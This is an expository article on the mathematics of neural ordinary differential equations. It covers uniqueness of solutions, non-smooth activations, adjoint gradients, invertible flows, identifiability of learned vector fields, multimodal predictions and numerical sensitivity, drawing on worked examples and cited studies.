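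The kinks slow sampling more as the number of weights d grows. In a simplified model whose coordinates are independent, Dinh and colleagues show that the step size must shrink as d^(−1/2) instead of d^(−1/4), so the computation per proposal grows as d^(3/2) instead of d^(5/4). They tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. At an acceptance rate of about 0.75, sampling was more than four times as efficient for a sigmoid network as for a ReLU network. In a separate test on estimating people's ages from photographs, the sampler accepted 55% of proposals on average for a sigmoid network and 22% for a ReLU network, with mean squared errors of 0.055 and 0.115. When each network was tuned to its best acceptance rate, however, both errors were about 0.053.

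### Vector fields that jump by design

In other models the jumps are deliberate. Hopfield networks, an early kind of neural network that computes by settling into a resting state, usually need activations so steep that they nearly jump between −1 and 1. Forti and Nistri (2003), in *Global Convergence of Neural Networks With Discontinuous Neuron Activations*, studied the limit, in which the activations do jump. The equation has the same form as in the later work by Forti and colleagues,

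dx/dt = Bx + T g(x) + I,

but each activation g is a bounded, non-decreasing function that may have jumps. They use Filippov's definition because its solutions approximate those of real circuits with very steep components. Every starting state has at least one solution for all time, since g is bounded and the decay term Bx outweighs it far from the origin.

Uniqueness depends on the connections T. With one neuron, g(x) = sign(x), B = −1, T = −1 and no input, the equation is dx/dt = −x − sign(x). Starting from 1, the state follows 2e^(−t) − 1, reaches 0 at t = 0.69 and stays there. With T = 2, the equation is dx/dt = −x + 2 sign(x), and a state at 0 can stay there, rise towards 2 or fall towards −2. For a single neuron, the condition that Forti and Nistri place on the connections requires T to be negative, which excludes T = 2. In general, the condition ensures that all solutions approach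 a single resting state, and with further conditions they arrive in finite time. The outputs may still not settle. In a two-neuron example, the state settles at 0 while the outputs switch between −1 and 1 forever. After passing through an electrical filter that smooths out fast changes, the outputs would converge.

The hard-max limit of attention also jumps. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* studies

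dx_i/dt = (the token y with the highest score x_i · By) − x_i,

in which each token moves towards its highest-scoring token. The paper's uniqueness proof doesn't need Filippov's theory, because under its assumptions no solution ever meets a jump. The tokens lie inside a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are themselves tokens. The proof assumes that B is symmetric and positive definite and that each corner scores itself strictly higher than any other corner. The corners then stay still and divide the polytope into convex cells, one for each corner. A token inside a cell heads straight for its corner v along

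x_i(t) = v + e^(−t)(x_i(0) − v),

and because the cell is convex, the line never leaves it. The theorem excludes tokens that start on a boundary between cells, and there uniqueness can fail. With tokens at −1, 1 and x, and B = 1, the middle token obeys dx/dt = sign(x) − x, so from 0 it can go either way.

In real attention, with any finite sharpness and small enough steps, all tokens eventually converge to a single point, whereas in the limiting hard-max equation they stay at their separate corners forever.

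### Learning where the jumps are

Friction produces true jumps, because it reverses direction as soon as a moving object does. Murari and colleagues model a block on a spring, pushed back and forth over a rough surface:

dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q − 0.1p + cos(ωt) − 0.5 sign(p).

When the push and the spring nearly balance, the block sticks, and in Filippov's terms the state slides along the line p = 0. An ordinary neural ODE trained on this system must replace the jump with a steep slope. Murari and colleagues instead locate the jump first and train the network afterwards. They estimate velocities from the measured positions, flag the places where the velocity changes most abruptly, and fit a plane through the flagged points with a method that tolerates outliers. The network then receives an extra input that records which side of the plane the state is on. The network is otherwise continuous,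 so the learned field can jump only at the plane. A large enough network can approximate any field of this kind to any accuracy away from the jump. Because the plane is fixed before training, gradient descent never has to move a jump.

Measurement noise limits the method because estimating a velocity means dividing a small difference in position by a short time. If the positions have errors of about 0.01 and the samples are 0.01 units of time apart, a velocity estimated from the samples immediately before and after a point has an error of about 0.7, almost as large as the friction jump of 1. A formula of Murari and colleagues implies that using 21 samples could reduce the error to 0.036 at best, but this also blurs the jump over 0.2 units of time. Some jumps do not appear in the data at all. In dx/dt = sign(y), dy/dt = 0, which is the Hamiltonian example with H = |p| and the variables renamed,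 no trajectory crosses the jump, so the measured velocity does not change along any trajectory.

The method followed trajectories of the friction system and a three-variable climate model of the ice ages more accurately than smooth neural ODEs with about ten times as many weights. It doesn't guarantee unique solutions, because the learned velocities on both sides could point away from the plane even where the true ones point towards it. In some experiments, the researchers added a penalty for predicted velocities whose component perpendicular to the plane points the wrong way, which discourages this error but doesn't rule it out.

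### The adjoint equation with ReLU

Training a neural ODE requires the derivative of the training error with respect to the state at each time t, written λ(t). The adjoint equation gives it:

dλ/dt = −Jᵀ λ,

solved backwards from the final time. J is the matrix of slopes of f at the current state, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. With ReLU, J can jump, but by Carathéodory's theorem the equation still has exactly one solution.

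Uniqueness doesn't ensure that the adjoint λ is the true derivative. For example, the right-hand side of dz/dt = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so the derivative of z(1) with respect to z(0) is e ≈ 2.72. A solution that starts at 0 stays at the kinks of both ReLUs, where the software sets both slopes to 0, so the adjoint equation gives 1 instead of e. From any other starting point, it gives the correct value.

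Marx and Pauwels (2022), in *Path differentiability of ODE flows*, prove that such errors are rare. They assume that f is Lipschitz and *path differentiable*, which means that the chain rule holds along every reasonable path whichever slope is chosen at a kink. For |z|, the choice of slope at 0 makes no difference because a path that crosses 0 spends no time there and a path that rests at 0 has zero velocity. Almost any Lipschitz function that a program computes from ordinary formulas is path differentiable. Marx and Pauwels show that the flow map inherits this property, and that for almost every starting state the adjoint method gives the true derivative, whichever slopes the program uses at the kinks. It follows that gradient descent with small steps still approaches points that meet a generalised version of the usual condition for a minimum.

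At the exceptional starts, the error can depend on the choice of slopes. Their example is

dx/dt = (1 − y)|x|, dy/dt = 1,

starting at x = y = 0. After two units of time, x returns to its starting value from any start with y = 0, so the true derivative is 1. Depending on which slope between −1 and 1 represents |x| at 0 at each moment, the formal calculation can give anything from 1/e to e. A program that uses the same slope throughout happens to get 1.

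These results assume that f itself is Lipschitz, so they don't cover the gradient of a ReLU energy. For such a field, the adjoint equation can be wrong for a whole range of starting points. Let E(z) = −z − ReLU(z), so that the downhill velocity is 1 below 0 and 2 above it. A state starting at z0 between −1 and 0 reaches 2(1 + z0) at t = 1, so the true derivative is 2. But the velocity is constant on each side of 0, so J is 0 there and the adjoint equation gives 1. Differentiating through the steps of Euler's method also gives 1, however short the steps are. A correct calculation would also have to multiply by the speed after the jump divided by the speed before it.

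### Two ways to compute gradients

One can compute gradients by solving the adjoint equation, or by replacing the differential equation with N Euler steps and differentiating through them, as for an ordinary residual network. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* proves that the two gradients differ by at most C/N, for some constant C, if both the activation and its slope are Lipschitz. Tanh, softplus and GELU meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't because its slope jumps. On images of handwritten digits, with softplus and 10 to 1,000 steps, both the outputs and the gradients converged at the predicted rate. With ReLU, the outputs still converged at that rate, but the gap between the gradients shrank at first and then levelled off.

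The paper attributes this plateau to the discontinuous slope, but a jump in slope need not prevent the two gradients from converging. Take dz/dt = 1 + ReLU(z) from z(0) = −0.5555, which crosses the kink at speed 1. The true derivative of z(1) with respect to z(0) is 1.560, and differentiating through Euler's method misses it by 0.096 with 10 steps, 0.010 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. With N steps, the neuron is on in one path and off in the other for a time of only about 1/N, so the effect on the gradient vanishes as N grows. The plateau in the experiments may therefore come partly from the solver that computed the continuous gradient. The gap also didn't vary steadily with network size. It was largest for layers of 500 neurons and smaller for both 200 and 1,000.

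The mismatch had little effect on training. A ReLU neural ODE and a 200-step residual network had nearly identical training and test errors on the digits, although their gradients kept differing. The researchers suspect the errors stayed close because the task is easy, and expect them to differ more on harder tasks.

Their main theorem shows that gradient descent reduces the training error to zero exponentially fast if the layer is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough. The activation and its derivative must be Lipschitz, and the activation must not be a polynomial. The weights stay close to their random starting values, which also keeps the solutions unique throughout training. The theorem does not cover ReLU or quadratic activations, and solutions can blow up with a quadratic activation.

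Smoothness mattered less in the experiments than in the theorem. On the digits, softplus trained faster than ReLU and much faster than a quadratic activation. On small photographs and on forecasts of daily climate data, softplus, ReLU and GELU performed about equally. On sorting news articles by topic, softplus was fastest, followed by ReLU and then GELU, which meets every condition of the theorem.

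## What unique solutions allow one to conclude about a model

### Trajectories never meet

Suppose that a learned field f is Lipschitz and that two of its solutions are in the same state at time s. The solution through that state at time s is unique forwards and backwards, so the two agree at every time, including t = 0. Solutions with different starting states therefore never meet.

The argument that solutions can't meet needs uniqueness both forwards and backwards in time. The leaky bucket has it only forwards, and water levels that start out different meet at zero. The argument also only rules out two solutions being in the same state at the same time. If f changes with time, one solution may pass through a state that another left earlier. If f doesn't change with time, two solutions through the same state follow the same curve, one behind the other, so their curves can't cross.

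On a line, uniqueness rules out some very simple functions, because two different solutions can never meet. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, considered a function that sends −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The difference between the two solutions would change continuously from −2 to 2, so it would be 0 at some moment and the solutions would meet. No flow map on the line can make this swap. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE to do it, the model sent both inputs to about 0, which is the best compromise under a mean squared error. A residual layer x + f(x) can make the swap with f(x) = −2x, but only because one Euler step is a poor approximation. The exact solution of dz/dt = −2z multiplies the state by 0.135 in one unit of time and never changes its sign.

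In the plane, a flow can swap x and −x by a half turn about the origin. *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* (Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues, 2020) studies the map from x to −x in any number of dimensions. A flow can produce this map in even dimensions by pairing off the coordinates and rotating each pair by a half turn, but no flow can produce it in odd dimensions. The determinant of a flow map's derivative starts at 1 and can never be 0, so it stays positive, while the map from x to −x has determinant −1 in odd dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the training loss was higher in odd dimensions than in even ones, as predicted.

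Some maps are impossible in the plane too. In the main example of Dupont and colleagues, one class of points lies in a disk and the other in a ring around it, and the model applies a neural ODE and then a linear layer. The linear layer can separate the classes only if the flow map moves them to opposite sides of a straight line. The flow map is continuous and never merges points, so it turns a circle of ring points around the disk into a closed loop that still encloses the image of the disk. If the loop lies on one side of a line, so does everything inside it, and the flow map therefore cannot move the classes to opposite sides.

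A neural ODE can still fit a finite sample of such points, because the flow can squeeze the disk out through the gaps between the sampled points of the ring. Dupont and colleagues saw this happen, but the number of times the solver evaluated f nearly doubled during training, and the model did badly on a slice of the plane that they had withheld from the training data.

### Extra dimensions

Their remedy was to append zeros to each input and solve the equation in the larger space. One extra coordinate a is enough for the swap. The equations

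dx/dt = −πa, da/dt = πx

turn the point (1, 0) into (−1, 0) in one unit of time, and (−1, 0) into (1, 0). For the disk, an extra coordinate lets the flow lift it out of the ring's plane. Augmented models learned these functions quickly, and the number of evaluations hardly rose during training. Dupont and colleagues also tested both kinds of model on image classification, with equal numbers of weights:

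| Images | Neural ODE | Augmented neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.0% | 83.5% |

These gains don't show that nested classes caused the plain models' worse performance. An image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and points in that many dimensions have plenty of room to move around one another. Norcliffe and colleagues found that, with 50 training points, the loss in odd dimensions fell as the number of dimensions rose. They also showed that extra coordinates, besides providing room, can store velocities, which lets the model follow laws about acceleration.

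Kidger later showed that neural ODEs without extra dimensions can't approximate every function, while augmented ones can, even if their vector fields come from a restricted class. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same limit in ordinary layered networks without augmentation, so it isn't specific to differential equations.

Letting f vary with time doesn't lift the restriction, since different solutions still can't be in the same state at the same time. Time dependence does help when paths have to cross in space, because one solution can pass through a point after another has left it. *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* (2026) tested time-independent fields on a task that moves interleaved regions to different targets, and performance worsened as the interleaving became finer.

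### The flow map has an inverse

Exactly one trajectory leads to each final state, so solving the equation backwards from there recovers the start. Grönwall's inequality applies in both directions, so the flow map and its inverse are both continuous. (Computing the inverse accurately is a separate matter, because the backward equation may magnify errors.)

Some generative models depend on this inverse to calculate how probable an output is. They draw a starting state from a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and move it along a learned field. Following one trajectory, the logarithm of the probability density p changes at the rate

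d(log p)/dt = −(∂f1/∂z1 + … + ∂fd/∂zd).

For dz/dt = −z, the right-hand side of the formula is 1, so the density along each trajectory grows by a factor of e in one unit of time. A standard bell curve has density 0.399 at 0, which rises to 1.084 as the states move closer together. The formula works because each final state comes from only one initial state. Under the leaky-bucket equation, every bucket that started at a level between 0 and 1 is empty by t = 2, so the level 0 has positive probability and no density exists there.

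*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) counts neural ODEs and flow matching among the models whose maps have this inverse, and residual networks among those whose maps need not. For example, the layer x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x| and sends both −1 and 1 to 1. One-step generators need not be invertible either. A network trained to output the flow map directly approximates an invertible function, but may itself send two noise samples to the same picture.

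### Fixed points and basins

If f doesn't change with time, a state where f = 0 is a *fixed point*, and a solution that starts there stays there. Because solutions are unique, no other solution can reach it in finite time, though many may approach it. The starting states whose solutions approach a given fixed point form its *basin of attraction*. For dz/dt = z − z³, the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. Solutions that start at positive values approach 1, those that start at negative values approach −1, and 0 is the boundary between the two basins.

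Each starting state has only one solution, so no state belongs to two basins. A solution that starts on a boundary also stays on it. If it entered a basin, then by continuity all solutions starting close enough to it would enter as well, so its starting state would be inside the basin, not on the boundary. The *phase portrait* (the map of fixed points, basins and boundaries) is therefore determined by the learned equation and doesn't depend on which trajectories are plotted. Without uniqueness, it can be ambiguous. In the hard-max example dx/dt = sign(x) − x, a solution starting at 0 can converge to either 1 or −1.

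Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, used a phase portrait to check a classifier. Their model is

dx/dt = −x + A1 σ(A2 x + b2) + b1,

where σ is the activation. They choose one fixed point for each class in advance and fix part of A1 by solving a linear equation, so that the velocity there is 0 whatever values the remaining weights take. Training has to make these points attract the right inputs. The predicted class is that of the planted point nearest to the state at a fixed time T.

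Researchers trained a planar version of the model on a disk surrounded by a ring, with a planted attracting point for each class outside both shapes, at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Test accuracy averaged 93.4% over six runs, but the model did not work as designed. Training had created an extra attracting point inside the disk, at about (0.43, 0.02), and the disk's points spiralled into it. None of the disk's test points ended within 0.3 of the planted point for their class. The model still classified them correctly because the extra point happened to be nearer to that planted point than to the other one. When the researchers moved the planted points so that this no longer helped, accuracy fell to 77.6%. With a third coordinate and the original planted points, accuracy was 99.5%, and 94% of the disk's points ended within 0.3 of their planted point.

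A classifier that labels the left and right halves of the same region, with no nesting, reached 99.98% accuracy in the plane, so the training procedure wasn't the problem. On standard benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same number of weights but needed more computation.

Basins describe where trajectories end up after unlimited time, but a model stops at T. Pacifico and colleagues also trained a classifier on two interleaved spirals with T = 1.2. Of the 40 test trajectories they plotted that changed class on the way and eventually settled at the correct point, four were still on the wrong side at T. If f changes with time, there may be no fixed points, and one can instead measure how much the flow map stretches small displacements around each starting point. The logarithm of the largest stretch factor, divided by T, is the *finite-time Lyapunov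 exponent*. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) plotted it for a small classifier and found a ridge along the decision boundary. The ridge took about half the total time to develop its curved shape.

### Crossings in a projection

Learned states often have far more than two dimensions, but a plot shows only two of them, so trajectories can cross in the plot without meeting. Norcliffe and colleagues studied *second-order* neural ODEs, which learn an acceleration and a starting velocity. With zero acceleration, such a model can swap −1 and 1 in time T by giving each point the starting velocity −2x(0)/T. Both points are at position 0 at time T/2, but their velocities are 2/T and −2/T, so their full states differ.

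Trajectories that cross in a plot that leaves out some coordinates don't disprove uniqueness. A crossing does mean that the plotted coordinates have no vector field of their own, because the velocity there depends on a coordinate that isn't shown. Fixed points read from such a plot can also be wrong. In a plot of angle alone, a pendulum at the top of its swing can look like it is at a fixed point because its velocity is zero, but it is about to fall back.

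A delayed copy of a measurement can sometimes replace an unmeasured variable. Zhao and Park (2016), in *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories*, simulated a nerve cell with two variables, its voltage and a slower recovery variable, and assumed that only the voltage could be measured. They fitted a vector field to pairs of the current voltage and the voltage ten time units earlier. The phase portrait was distorted, but the model forecast the voltage well.

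Zhao and Park also tested how far one can trust the portrait. They fitted a two-variable model of decision-making, in which two fixed points represent the two choices, to 90 short trajectories with weak or moderate evidence for either choice. The learned field correctly predicted that one choice's fixed point disappears when the evidence is strong, a condition absent from training. They were less successful with a model of an animal's sense of direction, whose true field has a continuous ring of fixed points. The learned field had only a number of separate fixed points around the ring, some of them unstable. The true system would hold any direction indefinitely, while the learned one would eventually drift to one of a few. The portrait of a model with unique solutions can therefore describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the system.

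### One trajectory fits many vector fields

Consider two equations:

dy/dt = −y and dy/dt = −e^(−t).

Both have exactly one solution from every initial value, and from y = 1 both give e^(−t). From y = 2, the first gives 2e^(−t) and the second gives 1 + e^(−t). These are 0.74 and 1.37 at t = 1, and they approach 0 and 1 as t grows. The same problem occurs with fields that don't depend on time. The equation dy/dt = −y + 3 ReLU(y − 1) also gives e^(−t) from y = 1, because y never exceeds 1 and the ReLU term stays zero. From y = 2, its solution is 1.5 + 0.5e^(2t), which grows without limit.

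Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) showed in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that a single perfectly measured trajectory determines the field f among all continuous fields only if it comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region. If the trajectory misses even a small ball, one can change f inside the ball without affecting the trajectory.

Two *analytic* functions, meaning functions that equal their own power series near every point, must agree everywhere if they agree on a large enough set. Shumaylov and colleagues use this to prove that one trajectory on the attractor of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, determines the system's vector field uniquely among analytic ones. The attractor has dimension about 2.06, and any dimension above 2 is enough. The theorem applies to networks with tanh activations, which are analytic, but not to ReLU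 networks. It also requires exact agreement along the trajectory. A wide enough network of either kind can approximate the Lorenz field along the attractor to any accuracy and still be far off elsewhere.

A conserved quantity removes the guarantee even for analytic fields. A frictionless oscillator dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q keeps q² + p² constant, so if it starts at distance 1 from the origin, it circles there forever. Add (1 − q² − p²)q to the first equation and (1 − q² − p²)p to the second. The extra terms are 0 on that circle, so both systems produce the same data. From a start at distance 0.5, however, the original system stays at that distance, while the altered one spirals out toward 1. Consistent with this, Shumaylov and colleagues found in experiments on a larger system that learned models began to predict accurately outside their training region just as the system became chaotic.

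Measuring from many starts helps, provided that one measures the whole state. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, assume unlimited data without noise and prove that a neural ODE's field is then identifiable if and only if every state variable is observed. Splitting the field into a known law and a learned correction is another matter. In

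dx/dt = f(x) − k·x,

where f is a network and k an unknown decay rate, any change in k can be cancelled by a change in f. The same happens to the constants α, β, γ and δ in the earlier Lotka–Volterra model with learned corrections. The combined field is identifiable, but the constants have no definite meaning, and the fit learns nothing that a plain neural ODE would not.

The split can be identifiable when an unknown constant appears in more than one place. Loman and colleagues give the example dx1/dt = f(x2) − k·x1, dx2/dt = x1 − k·x2. Eliminating x1 leaves

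x2″ + 2k·x2′ + k²x2 = f(x2).

Since f depends on x2 alone, it can't imitate the term 2k·x2′. That fixes k, and then f, even if only x2 is observed.

Adding dimensions lets a neural ODE represent more functions, but it makes the vector field harder to identify and the internal state harder to interpret. Norcliffe and colleagues prove that infinitely many augmented fields produce the same motion in the original coordinates. When they trained an augmented model twice on the same motion, both runs matched the positions, but the extra coordinates followed different paths, and neither resembled the true velocity. The second-order model recovered the true velocity both times because its extra coordinates have to be velocities.

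Where the data leave f undetermined, the design of the model and its training determine what f does. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove a version of this for partial differential equations. In their result, the regularisation (the training penalty that favours simple functions) determines the field away from the visited states. Zhao and Park's decision-making experiment shows how much this can matter. Their model includes a term that pulls every state back towards the origin. A competing model without this term had half the training error, but its error on the unseen condition was 0.244, compared with 0.002 for theirs, because its trajectories moved into regions where it had no data.

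Interventions can supply the missing data by pushing the system into states it doesn't visit on its own. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) compares three theories of decision-making: decay towards one fixed point, accumulation along a line of fixed points, and a choice between two wells. These theories can produce indistinguishable trajectories. With data from interventions, a nonlinear model recovered all three vector fields. A linear model given the same kind of data merged the two wells into a single fixed point, since no linear field can have two separate wells.

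### One answer where the system has several

A neural ODE with a Lipschitz field gives one output for each input even if the real system has several. For example, suppose a system follows dx/dt = r + x², where r is −1 in half of the experiments and 1 in the other half, and nobody records r. From x = 0, the state at t = 1 is −0.76 or 1.56. A model that takes only the starting state as input and minimises squared error learns to predict the average, 0.40, which no experiment produces.

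In *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) ran this experiment with r hidden. The network trained on squared error averaged the trajectories that settle and the ones that run away. Flow matching recovered both kinds, and so did a *mixture density network*, which outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves. The mixture network was far more accurate than flow matching with 50 training trajectories and about equally accurate with 10,000.

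*Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues, 2025) compares a deterministic network with flow matching at predicting a coin-flip bet, which either wins or loses the stake. The average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the true ones was 56.2 for the deterministic network and 8.3 for flow matching. Flow matching also reproduced both shapes of a beam that buckles left or right under a load.

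*Bi-FORK* (Zimmel, Hendriks et al., October 2026) extends this approach to much larger systems, with tests on up to 260,000 points. It generates a whole trajectory at once, so that one end of a beam can't buckle left while the other buckles right. To find more of the possible outcomes, it generates several trajectories together and pushes similar ones apart. For one porous material with two equally likely buckled shapes, this changed the split between samples from 80/20 to 56/44. The method is not yet reliable on harder cases. For materials with four shapes, it found all four in only about half of the test cases, and pushing samples apart can move a valid one away from the true solution.

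The vector fields of these generators still have one solution from each noise sample, and different samples lead to different outcomes. But because the flow map is continuous, it sends some samples between separate groups of outcomes. If the vector field has Lipschitz constant L, the flow map stretches distances by at most a factor of e^L in one unit of time. To split a standard bell curve into equal groups near −1 and 1, it must stretch a small interval around 0 across the gap between −0.9 and 0.9. If L = 5, at least about one sample in 200 starts in that interval and lands in the gap, where no real outcome lies. Guilhoto and colleagues observed such bridges between outcomes in their flow-matching models.

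In each of these experiments, something unrecorded determines the outcome. None involves a state with several solutions like the one in the square-root equation. For dx/dt = r + x², the unrecorded quantity is r, and adding r to the state with dr/dt = 0 makes the future unique again. For the beam, it is a tiny push. An ideal straight beam would stay straight, and the simulation by Hendriks and colleagues pushes it slightly when that state becomes unstable.

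Guilhoto and colleagues' experiment with a particle pulled by three fixed bodies shows that the weights a mixture network gives to outcomes can indicate why the outcomes vary. When a hidden random choice decided which body was active, the network gave the outcomes the same weights for every starting position. When all three bodies were active and the starting position was noisy, the weights were uncertain only near the centre, where the basins meet. Without that noise, the network divided the starting positions into separate basins.

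Osgood's integral suggests a way to tell a hidden disturbance from true branching. Under a Lipschitz equation, the time a disturbance needs to grow to a given size increases without limit as the disturbance shrinks, so an ideal beam should take longer to buckle the less it is disturbed. Under the square-root equation, that time stays bounded. An experimenter can therefore reduce the disturbance tenfold at a time, down to the smallest the apparatus can control, and see whether the delay keeps growing or levels off.

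## Unique solutions that are too sensitive to compute

Under a Lipschitz equation, a smaller disturbance takes longer to grow, but the growth can still be very fast. Consider

dz/dt = 20 tanh z,

a neural ODE with a single neuron and a weight of 20. It meets every condition of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem with L = 20, so each starting state has exactly one solution for all time. As with 2 tanh z, there is a formula for it:

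sinh z(t) = sinh(z0) e^(20t).

A state that starts at 10⁻⁸ reaches 2.28 at t = 1, and one that starts at −10⁻⁸ reaches −2.28. Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1. If an earlier layer produces z0 by subtracting two numbers close to 1, the rounding error can exceed 10⁻⁸ and decide the sign of z(1). When that sign is the model's classification of an image, the theorem guarantees that the exact input has only one class, but the class the computer returns can depend on rounding.

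Near 0, the gap between two solutions grows by the full Grönwall factor e^(LT), which is about 485 million for L = 20 and T = 1. Each extra decimal digit of precision in z0 extends the usable time by only ln(10)/20, or about 0.12. In double precision, solutions starting from z0 = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 and z0 = 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1, which would both be 0 in exact arithmetic, are still near 0 at t = 1 but reach 3.26 and −2.58 at t = 2.

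A problem that magnifies tiny errors this much is *ill-conditioned*, even though its solution is unique. The magnification comes from the equation, so even a perfect solver couldn't remove it, and a real solver adds errors of its own. The magnification also depends on the starting state. From z0 = 1, the same equation magnifies a small error by a factor of only 1.31 by t = 1.

The solutions of dz/dt = tanh(wz) are unique for every finite w, but as the slope w increases, the equation approaches dz/dt = sign(z), whose solutions branch at 0. A state that starts at 0 stays there, while one that starts at 10⁻⁸ reaches 0.26 at t = 1 for w = 20, 0.87 for w = 100 and 0.99 for w = 1,000. For w = 100, only states that start within about 10⁻²⁴ of 0 are still within 0.5 of it at t = 1, so in practice the equation behaves as if its solutions branched at 0.

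Some researchers have nevertheless cited uniqueness as a reason to expect robust models. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, describe one such argument, made by Yan and colleagues in 2020. Because solutions can't cross, a solution that starts between two others stays between them, which limits how far a disturbance can push it. But the outer two can start close together and end far apart, which makes the limit loose. Under dz/dt = 20 tanh z, the solution from 0 lies between those from 10⁻⁸ and −10⁻⁸, which end 4.57 apart. In two or more dimensions, a solution also need not stay between two others, because it can go around them.

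### Steepness, sensitivity, stiffness and chaos

Four properties of an equation are easy to confuse. A large Lipschitz constant means f is steep somewhere. Exponential sensitivity means a small gap between two solutions grows exponentially with time. Stiffness means some motion is so fast that explicit solvers, which calculate each step directly from states already computed, must take very small steps to remain stable. Chaos is exponential sensitivity that continues indefinitely even though the states stay in a bounded region.

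A large Lipschitz constant can occur without the other three. The equations

dx/dt = 100y, dy/dt = 0

have L = 100, so Grönwall's bound on the growth of a gap over one unit of time is e^100, or about 10⁴³. But y never changes and x moves at constant speed, so a gap grows at most about 100-fold, and in proportion to time. Euler's method gives the exact answer in a single step.

Exponential sensitivity doesn't require a large L, because the bound depends on the product LT. The equation dz/dt = tanh z has L = 1, but after 20 units of time, solutions that start at 10⁻⁸ and −10⁻⁸ reach about 2.28 and −2.28. The equation isn't chaotic either, since every nonzero solution moves steadily away from 0.

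For stiffness, consider

dz/dt = −1000(z − cos t).

The state drops onto a path close to cos t within a few thousandths of a time unit and then follows it. A step of 0.1 would be short enough to trace the cosine, but Euler's method with that step multiplies any deviation from the path by 1 − 100 = −99 each time, so ten steps magnify it by about 10²⁰. The method is stable only for steps below 0.002. The gap between any two exact solutions, however, shrinks by a factor of e^1000 in one unit of time. Stiffness always involves a large Lipschitz constant L relative to the time span, since motion that dies out quickly needs a steep field.

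Chaotic systems are always exponentially sensitive to small errors, but they don't need to be stiff or have a large Lipschitz constant L. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows on average by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit, so an error of 10⁻⁸ grows to about 1 after 20 units. Slowing the system down a thousandfold reduces L to less than 0.1 on the attractor, but the system is just as chaotic.

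| Equation | Time span | L | A small gap | Stiff? | Chaotic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = 100y, dy/dt = 0 | 1 | 100 | grows up to 100-fold | No | No |
| dz/dt = tanh z | 20 | 1 | grows up to 485 million-fold | No | No |
| dz/dt = −1000(z − cos t) | 1 | 1,000 | shrinks by e^1000 | Yes | No |
| Lorenz, slowed 1,000-fold | 20,000 | below 0.1 | grows about 100 million-fold | No | Yes |

### The logarithmic norm

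The Lipschitz constant is the same for −1000z and 1000z, but the *logarithmic norm* distinguishes them. Over a short time h, the linear equation dz/dt = Az multiplies the state by approximately I + hA, where I is the identity matrix. The logarithmic norm is the rate at which the largest stretch factor of that matrix departs from 1:

μ(A) = the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0.

Under Euclidean distance, the logarithmic norm μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. For a single number a, the norm is |a| and the logarithmic norm is a, so −1000z has norm 1,000 and logarithmic norm −1,000. In general, μ(A) lies between −‖A‖ and ‖A‖.

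For a nonlinear field, the matrix of slopes J at the current state takes the place of A. If μ(J) never exceeds a number m, the one-sided Lipschitz condition holds with constant m, and gaps grow by at most a factor of e^(mT). If m is negative, all gaps shrink exponentially and the field is *contracting*. Gaps therefore need not grow forwards in time, even when the field is steep. For example, dz/dt = −20 tanh z has L = 20, but μ is never positive, so gaps never grow. Solutions that start at 3 and −3 are within 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ of each other at t = 1.

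Eigenvalues with negative real parts are not enough to ensure contraction. In

dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −y,

both eigenvalues are −1, so every solution eventually approaches 0. But the logarithmic norm is 49, and a gap in y first produces a gap in x that is 37 times as large at t = 1. Since a neural ODE stops at a fixed time, what happens eventually may not matter.

The activation also affects the logarithmic norm μ. The Jacobian of the field σ(Ax + b) is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of σ's slopes at each neuron. Take A with rows (−1, 1.9) and (0, −1). If both neurons have slope 1, the logarithmic norm is −0.05 and gaps between solutions shrink. If the second neuron's slope falls to 0.1, the logarithmic norm rises to 0.50 and gaps can grow. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) computes, for a given A, the largest range of slopes over which μ(DA) stays below a chosen value.

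De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, report the logarithmic norm μ for a trained classifier of handwritten digits. A linear layer reduces each image from 784 pixels to 64 numbers, which evolve under dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) for one unit of time, and another linear layer gives the class. The slope of the activation σ is always between 0.1 and 1. The largest μ(DA), where D is any diagonal matrix of such slopes, was about 4.65, so the flow can magnify a small change in its input by a factor of up to e^4.65, or about 105. The first layer can magnify the change further.

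The model classified 97.7% of ordinary test images correctly. It was then tested against the *fast gradient sign method*, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. Accuracy fell to 49.5% when the amount was 0.06 and to 6.2%, worse than guessing, when it was 0.12. The factor of 105 is an upper limit on amplification that assumes the worst slopes throughout, not a measured value. The attack also exploits the linear layers. Experiments that lower the logarithmic norm and retest the model give better evidence that the flow matters.

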